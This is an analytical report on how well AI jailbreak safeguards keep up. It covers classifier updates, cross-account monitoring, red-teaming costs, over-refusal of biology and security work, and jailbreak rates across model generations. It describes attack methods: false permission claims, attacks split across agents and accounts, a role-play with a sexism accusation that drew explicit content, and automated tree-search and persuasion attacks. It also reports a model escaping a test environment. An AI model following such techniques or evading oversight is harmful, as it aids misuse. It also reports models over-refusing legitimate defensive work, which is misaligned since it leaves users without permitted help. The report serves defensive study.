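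However, automated probing has also defeated classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI had deployed commercially, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*.

A defence can also look strong because researchers tested only one style of attack. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of published jailbreak defences, found that results from single exchanges did not predict results from longer conversations on any of six models. Every defence designed for single exchanges made some attacks more successful. A developer that tests an update only against the attack it was meant to block could therefore miss a new weakness to other attacks.

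### What updates, monitoring and layers can add

Defenders reply that a safeguard can be useful even if a determined attacker eventually gets past it, partly because the attacker may need more attempts. In the experiments by Nasr's team, the automated attack typically needed 13 attempts to find its first success against an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 46 when the most resistant filter was in place. That filter still failed 71% of the time, and it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the system completed from 74% to 39%.

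Stronger safeguards can make jailbreaks much harder still to develop, as the increase from 10 minutes to seven hours that Davies describes suggests. Updates also raise an attacker's costs by limiting how long a jailbreak remains useful. For example, a jailbreak that cost $10,000 to develop and worked for 100 days would cost $100 per day of use. If the AI developer blocked it after 10 days, the cost would rise to $1,000 per day, as if the jailbreak had been ten times as expensive to develop. Updates have this effect only if the attacker cannot cheaply repair the jailbreak after each one.

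Developers can also look for the probing itself. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack needed hundreds of thousands of requests, and the institute ran it from accounts exempt from bans. It expects that the repeated blocks would have got a standard account banned. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added protections against the attack.

Closing one account does little if the attacker has many. In one case, attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about 30 targets and divided the work into tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic identified the operation by connecting evidence from separate sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that makes similar connections while an attack is under way. It groups related requests from different accounts, and when a group looks suspicious enough,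 a language model reviews the requests together.

The researchers tested the monitor on cyberattacks split across accounts and hidden in simulated traffic. A standard monitor, which checks one conversation at a time, caught these attacks only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. The new monitor caught them about 30% sooner than standard monitors did, with almost no delay for around 99% of traffic. After two months of red-teaming, Brown and colleagues found that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt on several accounts.

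The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, which is a concern for services with hundreds of millions of users. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that this kind of monitoring cut the success rate of one leading probing method from 77% to 0% and of another from 80% to 9%. They also found that attacks adapted to the monitoring succeeded up to 100% of the time, so the monitoring needs updates too.

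Defenders also use several safeguards together, relying on each to miss different attacks. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, and their failures are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. If both miss the same attacks, the figure stays at 10%. Attackers who adapt will look for attacks that both miss, and Nasr's team got past combinations of several filters. Two classifiers that check the same text are likely to share weaknesses. A classifier and an account monitor should share fewer, because wording that gets past the classifier does not erase an account's history of blocked requests.

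Researchers have little evidence on which combinations of defences work best. In earlier comparisons, including one that tried 19 attacks on nine defences, no single defence was best against every attack. According to *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), nobody had systematically tested combinations of defences that act at different stages.

### What real attackers ask for

Another reply is that most attackers lack the skill and patience of professional red-teamers. Talos, Cisco's security research group, examined this using prompt logs that attackers had left on computers running AI tools. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, which Talos published in August 2026, found none of the elaborate disguises that appear in jailbreak research. Most of the attackers claimed to have permission, for example by saying they owned the system they were attacking, and the models usually complied.

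The attackers' own skill largely determined how much harm they could do. One person with little understanding of programming had a model build a tool for flooding targets with internet traffic, supposedly to test a home network. The model began to object as the real purpose became clearer, but it had already supplied the basic tool. The person appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs that could take part in such attacks, but had to keep arguing with the model to get it to repair the tool.

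More capable operators built a system that split each attack among more than a dozen specialised AI agents, so that no single agent had the whole objective. The operators broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models had refused to help.

Some refusals held. One model would not run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, although the same user got help with other attacks by claiming to own the site. In another case, a model refused to look for weaknesses in an app, so the attacker switched to an uncensored model that did the search. In at least one attack, the resulting agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos also found uncensored AI for sale, as a subscription service called Luciferus that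 could generate malware.

The logs support the claim that many attackers are unskilled, but this is less reassuring than defenders assume, because an unskilled attacker does not need a sophisticated jailbreak if falsely claiming permission is enough. A classifier update may not help much, because an honest security tester could make the same claim in the same words. Checking the user's identity or authorisation would address the problem more directly.

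Talos's collection is not a representative sample. It covers people careless enough to leave logs behind, so it probably includes too few skilled attackers. It may also miss people who gave up after a refusal. Talos did not calculate a success rate. Its cases involve hacking, spam and fraud, so they provide little evidence about the stricter safeguards against biological weapons.

### Are attackers saving their best jailbreaks?

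The absence of sophisticated jailbreaks from these logs could mean that few attackers have them, or that those who do are waiting to use them. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that using a jailbreak risks revealing it to the developer, while saving it for a more capable model could make it more valuable. If attackers reason this way, the attacks that developers see today make safeguards look stronger than they are.

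The essay uses a simple model to work out when waiting pays. Let h be the jailbreak's half-life, the number of months after which it has a 50% chance of still working. Let τ be the number of months that AI capabilities take to double. The model assumes that each doubling adds a fixed amount to what the attacker can gain, equal to the gain from using the jailbreak today. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then:

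U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The first part is the chance that the jailbreak still works, which falls over time. The second is the gain if it does work, which rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

Δ* = h / ln 2 − τ

If the answer is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately. The essay takes τ to be about 4.3 months, based on how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete has been growing. If the jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months, the attacker should wait about 13 months. It would then have a 47% chance of still working and would be worth about four times as much if it did, so waiting nearly doubles its expected value. If the half-life is less than about three months, the attacker should not wait.

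Faster improvements to safeguards could therefore push attackers to use their jailbreaks sooner, which would give developers a chance to detect them. But a developer cannot write an update for a specific jailbreak it has never seen. An unused jailbreak expires only if a broader improvement happens to block it, someone else reports it, or it fails on a newer model. Secret software vulnerabilities, which some attackers stockpile, have survived for a median of about five years, according to one estimate cited in the essay.

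There is also some evidence that a jailbreak becomes more useful on a stronger model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* tested 28 jailbreaks on several Claude models. The jailbreaks reduced the small Haiku 4.5's performance by an average of 33.1%, but more capable models lost less, and the most advanced jailbreaks caused almost no loss.

The model leaves out reasons an attacker might act immediately, such as needing money quickly, fearing arrest, or expecting a rival to use the same technique first. The model also treats use as a single event, although an attacker could use a jailbreak sparingly now and keep it for later. As the essay acknowledges, the gain from misuse might grow faster or slower than the model assumes.

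The essay presents no case of an attacker saving a jailbreak. Good evidence would be a dated record, such as seized files or private messages, showing that someone had a working jailbreak and held it back until a stronger model came out. When a new technique appears just after a major release, developers could also test it on older models and search past traffic for earlier uses. If it had worked for a year without anyone using it, that would be consistent with saving, although the attacker might have only just discovered it. A repeated surge of such techniques after major releases would be stronger evidence.

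Some attackers do not wait. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking seller who built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) reports that a subscription chatbot for criminals was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. These sellers need a product that works today, so their behaviour is weak evidence about whether a government intelligence agency would be more patient.

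Jailbreaks that attackers hold back would distort some tests more than others. FAR.AI built its attacks mostly from public techniques, so its results could not include a method that was being kept secret. The UK AI Security Institute's experts invent their own attacks, so their tests depend less on what criminals reveal, but they could still miss a technique that another skilled group has found.

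### Preventing every jailbreak or limiting serious misuse

If the goal is to prevent every jailbreak, updates are not keeping up. The UK AI Security Institute has kept finding universal jailbreaks, even in well-defended models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Given the results from Nasr's team, another filter or round of training alone is unlikely to change this.

A more modest goal is to make serious misuse slow and visible enough for someone to intervene. The Frontier Model Forum's proposed severity ratings, which Ferreira describes, suit this goal because they distinguish serious jailbreaks from minor ones. A developer can meet the goal even if many minor jailbreaks work, but a single serious one can be enough to miss it.

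The best evidence that attackers are being slowed comes from biology. Experts now need more hours to find a jailbreak, but this matters less if they share or sell it, because novices can then use it without doing the work. Updates are most valuable once a jailbreak spreads, because the developer can then discover and block it more easily.

It is harder to judge how much misuse developers can see. Cross-account monitoring worked in simulated traffic, and Anthropic uncovered a real operation spread across many sessions, but developers rarely publish how many such operations they miss. Talos's logs came from the attackers' computers, so they don't show how often the companies noticed the misuse or closed the accounts. Some attackers in the logs got working tools before any refusal, which falls short of even the modest goal. When an attacker moves to an uncensored model on their own computer,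 the original developer can no longer slow the work or see it.

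## What does it cost to keep defences current?

Even the modest goal of making serious misuse slow and visible requires continual spending. Developers pay for staff, testing and computing, and sometimes postpone a product because its safeguards aren't ready. Safeguards also inconvenience users when they block harmless requests. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, but they are too incomplete to calculate a total cost.

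### Staff, red-teaming and bounties

Anthropic doubled the team working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch by transferring people from elsewhere in the company, which took them away from their previous work. Anthropic did not say how large the team was, so outsiders cannot calculate the salary cost.

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times to read jailbreak reports takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. Reproducing a jailbreak and retraining a classifier requires additional staff.

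By November 2026 Anthropic was moving staff on a larger scale. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had reassigned dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Only some of them will work on jailbreaks, because the work also includes protecting the models from theft and making them follow their users' intentions. Many came from the teams that train Anthropic's models, so the company has to choose between using these specialists to improve safeguards and using them to develop its next model.

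Red-teaming takes thousands of hours. For the first constitutional classifiers, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. From usage logs, they estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on it, plausibly between about 3,200 and 7,400. In a week-long public challenge in February 2025, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 more hours. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes to the four challenge participants who got answers to all eight questions.

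That works out at about $15 for each hour of attack, which is cheap because the other 335 people received nothing. At an assumed professional rate of $100 an hour, the same effort would have cost $370,000. Prize money is therefore a poor guide to what red-teaming is worth, and a developer can't count on so many volunteers for every update.

Testing also gets more expensive as safeguards improve, because testers have to search longer to find each vulnerability. In the experiments by Cunningham and colleagues, red-teamers needed 198,000 queries and an estimated 1,736 hours to find one serious vulnerability in the newest system, nearly four times as many queries per vulnerability as in the older design. The expense also recurs. Anthropic ran another bounty round on an updated classifier before deploying it, and has an ongoing bounty programme for universal jailbreaks of models already in use.

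Automated red-teaming replaces some of this labour with computing. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol, which would cost over $1 million at an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour. A routine update can be cheap, as Sangfor's two hours of human work per threat suggest, but finding out whether the updated defence withstands people who are trying to break it is usually expensive.

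### Why the computing bill fell

A safety classifier adds to the cost of every request. The 2025 constitutional classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A service that spends $10 million a month on computing would pay an extra $2.37 million. Anthropic puts the overhead of the 2026 system at roughly 1%, which would be about $100,000 a month for the same service.

This comparison flatters the newer system somewhat. The 1% figure is for Claude Opus 4, which is more expensive to run than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a larger bill. But Cunningham and colleagues also compared four designs on a common scale, and the saving was still large:

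| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Internal probe, then a classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Reading the request and answer together made the system harder to fool but raised the cost by half, because a larger model now had to check the answers. The researchers recovered the money by using the expensive classifier only on suspicious exchanges. Suppose it costs 1 unit to run that classifier on an exchange. The small classifier costs about a third as much, reads everything, and passes on about 10% of the traffic, so the average cost per exchange is:

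1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

This is less than half the cost of running the large classifier on everything. Newer classifier models and more efficient software reduced the cost further, and together the changes made the system 5.4 times cheaper than the single classifier.

The small classifier could afford to be oversuspicious, because a flag led only to another check and not to a refusal. It still read every exchange, though, and accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost. In the final design a probe does this job almost for free and passes on about 5.5% of the traffic:

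0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

That is about an eighth of 0.43, in line with the roughly eightfold saving that the researchers report.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance. Anthropic compares that figure with the newer system's 0.05% and reports an 87% drop. Compared with the later version of the older design in the table, the drop is about a third. Both intermediate designs refused less often than the final one, so Anthropic accepted a few more refusals in return for lower computing costs and stronger protection.

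### What false positives cost users

Even a low false positive rate affects many requests on a large service. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests a day, and each false positive makes the user spend five minutes rewording the request or finding another way to do the job. The last column is for someone who sends 100 harmless requests a day.

| False positive rate | Harmless requests blocked per day | Users' time lost per day | One user's average wait between blocks |
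|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 833 hours | 1 day |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 83 hours | 10 days |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8 hours | 100 days |

At 1%, the lost time equals the working day of more than 100 people. At 0.01%, most users would seldom notice the safeguard.

Some users can face a much higher false-positive rate than the average, because false positives cluster in the subjects that a classifier guards. Suppose that 2% of the million requests, or 20,000, concern biology, and that all the false positives fall among them. An overall rate of 0.1% would then mean that the service blocks 5% of harmless biology requests. A biologist who sends 100 requests a day would see about five refusals, while a novelist might never see one.

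### How Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier

Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could substantially help someone develop a weapon. Legitimate research often looks similar to weapons work. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

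A classifier that blocks nearly the whole subject doesn't have to make these distinctions. Anthropic started with one, which let it release the model for other uses while it worked on a more precise classifier. It says that waiting for the more precise one would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. People with biology questions were worse off in the meantime, because even a request to interpret a lab result could go to a less capable model. Anthropic calls this switch a fallback.

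To narrow the classifier, Anthropic rewrote its written rules, or constitution, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Staff then retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic announced the new version on 7 August, about two months after the launch. In its tests, the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology-related requests to the weaker model.

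The 85% figure counts every diverted request, including those the classifier was right to divert, so it is not a reduction in the false positive rate. Anthropic says the classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, but it gave no before-and-after attack success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop in diversions came from shrinking the safety margin.

The change mainly helps patients, students and healthcare workers. Fable 5 still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program verifies the identity of professionals in these fields and gives them access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Fewer of their requests are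 then blocked, but Anthropic has to check applicants.

### The complaint from security teams

People who defend computer systems have a similar problem, often with less time to spare. In *The safety penalty*, an opinion article published by Cisco's Talos group, Bianco (2026) argues that safeguards meant for the general public obstruct work such as analysing malware or explaining how an exploit works. When a model refuses, the analyst has to do the job by hand, perhaps during an attack.

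His main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual hosted model to help investigate, but the model refused. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which did the analysis but delayed the response. Bianco points out that working with open-weight models is Hugging Face's business, and that most organisations could not have switched so quickly. He advises security teams to record how often their models refuse and to have a replacement ready.

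Bianco also writes that attackers face none of this penalty, which is an overstatement. In the attackers' logs that Talos published the same month, one person had to keep arguing with a model to get a tool repaired. But attackers can choose when to work and which model to use, while a security team handling an incident needs an answer immediately.

If an open-weight model can analyse the same malware, blocking the request slows the defender but withholds little from an attacker. Bianco thinks open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, such cases would be common, except in work that only the most capable models can do.

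Anthropic says it accepted the extra refusals so that it could make Fable 5's other abilities widely available, and that it will keep reducing false positives. In the meantime, passing blocked requests to another model helps, but only if that model can and will do the task. Security teams also need to know before an emergency which requests will get through, which is harder to predict when the classifier changes with every update.

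### Testing every update on every model

The work grows further when a developer serves several models. An update that works well on one can block too much or miss attacks on another, so a careful developer tests each combination. It also has to repeat its tests for older attacks, because retraining can weaken protection that used to work. If M is the number of models and T_k is the number of attack types that the developer tests at update k, the number of tests over U updates is:

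N = M × (T_1 + T_2 + … + T_U)

Suppose a developer updates its safeguards every two weeks, or 26 times a year. It starts with 20 known attack types and adds one with each update, so it tests 21 types at the first update and 46 at the last. That adds up to 871 tests a year for one model and 5,226 for six. Six is a plausible number, since Anthropic ran its June comparison on Fable 5 and five earlier Claude models.

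Human testing grows in the same way. If red-teamers spend 50 hours on each model after each update, one model needs 1,300 hours a year and six need 7,800. The total for six models is more than four times the time spent red-teaming Anthropic's 2026 classifier system.

Developers can avoid much of this testing when the same classifier guards every model. They could run the full set of tests once per update, then a tenth of it on each model to look for unexpected differences. In the example, this would take about 1,394 tests, just over a quarter of the original number. The shorter check could miss an attack that works on only one model, such as a request in a code that the others can't read.

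Internal probes make this shortcut harder to use. Each model needs its own probe, so six models need six full sets of tests. This design made Anthropic's classifiers very cheap to run, but it also makes them more expensive to maintain across a range of models.

### Holding back new models

When safeguards aren't ready, a developer can release a model with very broad blocking, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or it can wait. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, pushing back some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address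 security*).

Johnson's article partly merges the release pause with another decision in the same essay, to delay training the next model by at least six weeks. The training delay is meant to improve security and alignment, and Anthropic will review it in January. The release pause has no announced end date and depends on the classifiers. Anthropic has not published the standard they must meet, so outsiders can't judge how far away a release is.

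Amodei called such delays costly but did not estimate the lost sales. Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors did not seem alarmed. This is weak evidence about the cost of the pause, because the essay announced several measures at once and share prices move for many reasons. The pause also does not reduce the work of updating safeguards on models that Anthropic has already released, since customers still use them and people keep finding new jailbreaks.

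## Are older models easier to jailbreak?

When two models are a generation or more apart, the older one is usually easier to jailbreak. Between versions released only months apart, protection can get better or worse, and sometimes both in different subjects. The developer can matter more than the release date. In July 2026, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but dozens in SpaceXAI's newest. An older model's weakness may matter less if the model is of little use to an attacker even when jailbroken.

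### Explicit content from Claude Opus 4.6

In August 2026 the news site TechCrunch asked Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released that February, for explicit sexual content, which Anthropic's rules forbid. The model complied with all ten requests, according to a French account of the tests, Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (2026). Ten requests is a small sample, but ten successes in a row would be unlikely if the model complied less than about three-quarters of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). The model's training did not stop it from complying with direct requests, so strictly speaking nobody had to jailbreak it.

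TechCrunch also tried a technique from an independent researcher in the UK, which builds up a role-play over several exchanges, then accuses the model of sexism for being more cautious about a female character than a male one. It worked in five tests, and again in a scenario that TechCrunch wrote itself, in which the model had at first refused. It also worked on Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5, but not on Opus 4.7 or Opus 5. An outside AI safety researcher reviewed the tests and considered the method reasonable, according to a Chinese account, 凤凰网's *离谱！道德绑架就能让Claude生成色情内容* (2026).

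The newer models clearly resist this one technique better. The tests can't show how well they would resist a technique that someone developed by practising on them.

The older models still had many users. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, recorded about 1.17 million requests to Opus 4.6 on one day in August, totalling 46 billion tokens. On its busiest day that month, Haiku 4.5, which came out in October 2025, received 5 million requests totalling 39 billion tokens. These figures exclude customers who used either model through Anthropic itself, Amazon or Microsoft.

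Anthropic replied that it strengthens its safeguards with each new model. It said that in research it had published the year before, sexual or romantic role-play made up less than 0.1% of conversations. It also argued that a weakness on sexual content does not imply a similar weakness on cyberattacks or biology, which have separate protections. In July the company had explained that it places forbidden content on a spectrum from harmless to harmful, and may respond to the mildest cases only with closer monitoring.

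The point about separate protections is sound, because a classifier that looks for biological weapons doesn't depend on how the model handles erotica. But that also means good results on weapons don't show that the protections against sexual content work, and one of the main worries there is children. Claude's terms require users to be at least 18, yet 3% of 13- to 17-year-olds told the Pew Research Center in 2025 that they had used it. Even if only 0.1% of Opus 4.6's requests on that August day had been sexual, that would have been about 1,170 requests on OpenRouter alone. Anthropic's figure was for conversations, so the share of developers' requests could be higher or lower.

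### Comparisons across model generations

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found, in a broader test, that attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a single family. The researchers wrote 60 harmful questions, ten in each of six categories such as violence and self-harm, and tried 11 published attack methods with every question on four Llama and eight GPT models.

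The researchers counted a jailbreak attempt as successful only if the model understood the harmful question and answered it completely, so even a willing reply failed if it drifted onto another subject. To apply this rule at scale, they trained a small model to pick out the parts of each reply that addressed the original question and judge only those. It agreed with human labels on 95% of 330 difficult cases, compared with 29% to 81% for eight existing methods.

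Contrary to the trend, they found that smaller models sometimes resisted attacks better than larger ones, because the smaller models couldn't follow a complicated attack and produced something incoherent. An old, weak model can therefore look safe in a test like this, although a simpler attack might still work on it.

The test also favoured newer models. When an attack method involved developing prompts on a model, Huang and colleagues used Llama 2 or GPT-4o mini, then sent the resulting prompts to all 12 models. This made some of the attacks better suited to older models. The methods were also public, so the developers of the newest models had time to train against them. The results are good evidence that newer models resist attacks already in circulation, which many people copy, but weaker evidence about attackers who adapt.

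Xu and colleagues found a similar gap between generations in models released from 2023 to 2025. Attacks succeeded least often against OpenAI's o1-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 17% of the time on average. But the most advanced attacks, which used several turns or combined techniques, succeeded more than half the time.

### Differences between developers

Each model family has improved, but gaps between families remain. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) compared models from four developers using human ratings of how harmful their answers were. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most resistant, followed by GPT-5, Alibaba's Qwen Omni and Mistral's Pixtral Large. The odds of a more harmful rating were 1.3 times as high for GPT-5 as for Claude, and 9.6 times as high for Pixtral Large. The developers' previous models had ranked in the same order.

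The prompt accounted for even more of the variation than the model did, so a handful of prompts, like those in the TechCrunch tests, is a poor basis for ranking models in general.

FAR.AI's tests of successive versions, which used the same static attacks as its main comparison, give a clear example of how little a newer version can change. Timm and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June 2026, and their successors two weeks later. They found no universal jailbreaks in Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or either model's successor, so the test can't show whether the newer versions of these two were stronger.

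The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, however, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. The random attacks also produced more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5. Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous models resisted these attacks better than SpaceXAI's latest model.

These comparisons cover only a short period. The "older" models were the newest publicly available ones when FAR.AI tested them, so the results can't show how well a model resists jailbreaks after a year or two. In the first round of screening, the older Claude and GPT models also ran at higher reasoning settings than their successors, which may have helped them slightly.

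### Why the newest model did worst in an Italian study

The strongest evidence against the common claim that older models are easier to jailbreak comes from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests, on subjects from hate speech and bad medical advice to malware and child abuse. Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, came out a few weeks before 22 September, about three months after Fable 5 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*).

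All three models faced two kinds of automated attack. In the tree search, an uncensored open-weight model writes several versions of a harmful request, keeps those that come closest to working and develops them further, for up to three rounds. In the persuasion attack, the same model rewrites the request only once, for example by claiming authority or presenting a hypothetical case. Five models from different companies then judged the apparent successes, and Franco counted only answers that at least four of them rated harmful.

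| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Cybersecurity requests only | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Child safety requests only | 10.78% | 5.15% | 5.02% |

Each model faced 15,652 attempts, so chance can't explain the differences in the combined rates. The study's design raises more doubt. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two and used a newer attacking model, because the original attacker was no longer the strongest available. A better attacker would make Fable 5.1 look weaker than it is.

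Franco gives some good reasons to think this isn't the whole explanation. The two attacking models are similar in size and come from the same Qwen family. In the tree search, success on child safety requests fell from 10.2% against Fable 5 to 5.5% against Fable 5.1, which a stronger attacker would not explain. He also argues that a better attacker should help both kinds of attack about equally, whereas persuasion gained far more. This is less convincing, because a tree search can make up for a clumsy first draft by trying again, while a single rewrite depends entirely on how well the attacker writes. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the matter, but Franco has not done so.

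The order of the other two models also depends on how strict the judges are. If two votes out of five were enough, Opus 4.8 would do slightly worse than Fable 5.1. Fable 5 did best under every rule. It is fairly safe to conclude that Fable 5 was stronger than the older Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 probably lost some of that protection, but how much is uncertain.

An average over so many subjects also hides how the models differ on particular dangers. The older model, Opus 4.8, was the easiest to jailbreak for cyberattacks. It gave harmful help on 26.7% of attempts involving phishing or ransomware and 21.9% of those involving exploits, while both Fable models were at or near zero. Fable 5.1's worst subjects were psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, and white-collar crime, at 31.7%. Fable 5 had the highest rate of the three on misinformation.

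Opus 4.8's weakness on exploits is consistent with FAR.AI's finding of no universal cyber jailbreak in the same model. FAR.AI looked for a single reusable technique, while Franco counted every success by an attacker that wrote a new prompt for each request, so a model can fail fairly often in Franco's test and still have no universal jailbreak. The two studies agree about static attacks. When Franco wrapped requests in codes and role-play templates, Opus 4.8 failed in 0.17% of attempts and Fable 5 in 0.04%.

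### How a new version can lose protection

One explanation is that developers want new models to refuse less. Fable 5 launched with an unusually large safety margin, and users complained about harmless requests that it wouldn't answer. In Franco's study it returned an answer to only 56% of the attack prompts, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1 and 91% for Opus 4.8. An empty reply can't be harmful, so the attack success rate has two parts:

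attack success rate = share of prompts answered × share of answers that are harmful

Franco's results for the tree search imply these values:

Fable 5: 0.52 × 9.7% ≈ 5.0%

Fable 5.1: 0.73 × 12.1% ≈ 8.8%

If Fable 5.1 had answered as few prompts as Fable 5, its rate would have been about 6.3% (0.52 × 12.1%). So roughly two-thirds of the increase came from answering more often, though this split is approximate because the two models answered different prompts.

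Franco describes much of Fable 5's advantage in the tree search as a difference in refusals rather than robustness. This distinction matters less to the public, since a refusal protects people whatever its cause, but users may have lost harmless answers along with the harmful ones. The study included no harmless requests, so it can't show whether Fable 5.1 struck a reasonable balance between blocking harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

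Fable 5.1's higher answer rate does not explain its persuasion results. If it had answered only as often as Fable 5, it would still have failed in about 5.8% of persuasion attempts, compared with Fable 5's 0.42%. Unless the newer attacker caused the difference, something in Fable 5.1's training made it more likely to comply when given a plausible excuse.

Retraining a model can also fix one weakness and create another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that in long conversations the model handled the topic of biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but handled surveillance and influence operations worse. Anthropic also tested the model as an agent, without the extra safeguards used in normal service. Of the models compared, it helped with legitimate security tasks most often and refused malicious ones least often. This result fits the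 idea that training a model to be more helpful can weaken its refusals, but doesn't prove it.

Safeguards around the model can make up for such losses. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 a temporarily wider safety margin against cyber jailbreaks and judged its cyber safeguards about as robust as Fable 5.1's. Franco's study didn't try to model all the filters and monitoring a company may use in production, so his figures probably overstate how often the same attacks would succeed there.

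New abilities can also create new ways to jailbreak a model. A model that follows long instructions more reliably will follow a complicated jailbreak more reliably too, the reverse of what Huang and colleagues saw in small models. Its refusal training then has to cover requests that its predecessor would have misunderstood.

Losses like these are easy to miss. A developer that tested only cybersecurity and child safety would have found Fable 5.1 almost as well protected as Fable 5, and would have learned nothing about psychological manipulation. A newer version can be less well protected in some subjects, so the tests need to be repeated in each one.

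### How much harm a jailbroken older model can do

The ease of jailbreaking a model and the harm it can then do are separate quantities. Suppose an older model gives in to half of all attempts, but its instructions for some attack work only 1% of the time. A newer model gives in to 5% of attempts, and its instructions work 40% of the time. The chance that one attempt leads to a working attack is:

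Older model: 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.5%

Newer model: 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%

In this example, the newer model is ten times harder to jailbreak but four times as dangerous per attempt. Retrying widens the gap in danger, because it can get an attacker past the newer model's safeguards but can't make the older model more skilled. An attacker needs 20 attempts on average to get an answer from the newer model and two from the older one, which is a trivial difference if each attempt costs less than a dollar and nobody closes the account.

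Anthropic relies on similar reasoning. When it brought Fable 5 back in July, it set up Opus 4.8 to receive the cybersecurity requests that its classifiers blocked. In Franco's tests, Opus 4.8 was much more likely to help with exploits, so an attacker might have got more help from it than from Fable 5. The arrangement makes sense only if Opus 4.8 can do much less damage when it complies.

The severity scale Anthropic drafted in July 2026 also scores the two quantities separately, and it measures an attacker's gain relative to the other tools available at the time. By that standard, jailbreaking Opus 3 for cyberattacks would probably gain a criminal very little, because they could download a better model with no working safeguards.

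This argument fails for harms that take little skill. An older model can write explicit material for a teenager, or abusive messages to a classmate, about as well as a new one. For those uses, a model that is easier to jailbreak is less safe, regardless of how it scores on science tests.

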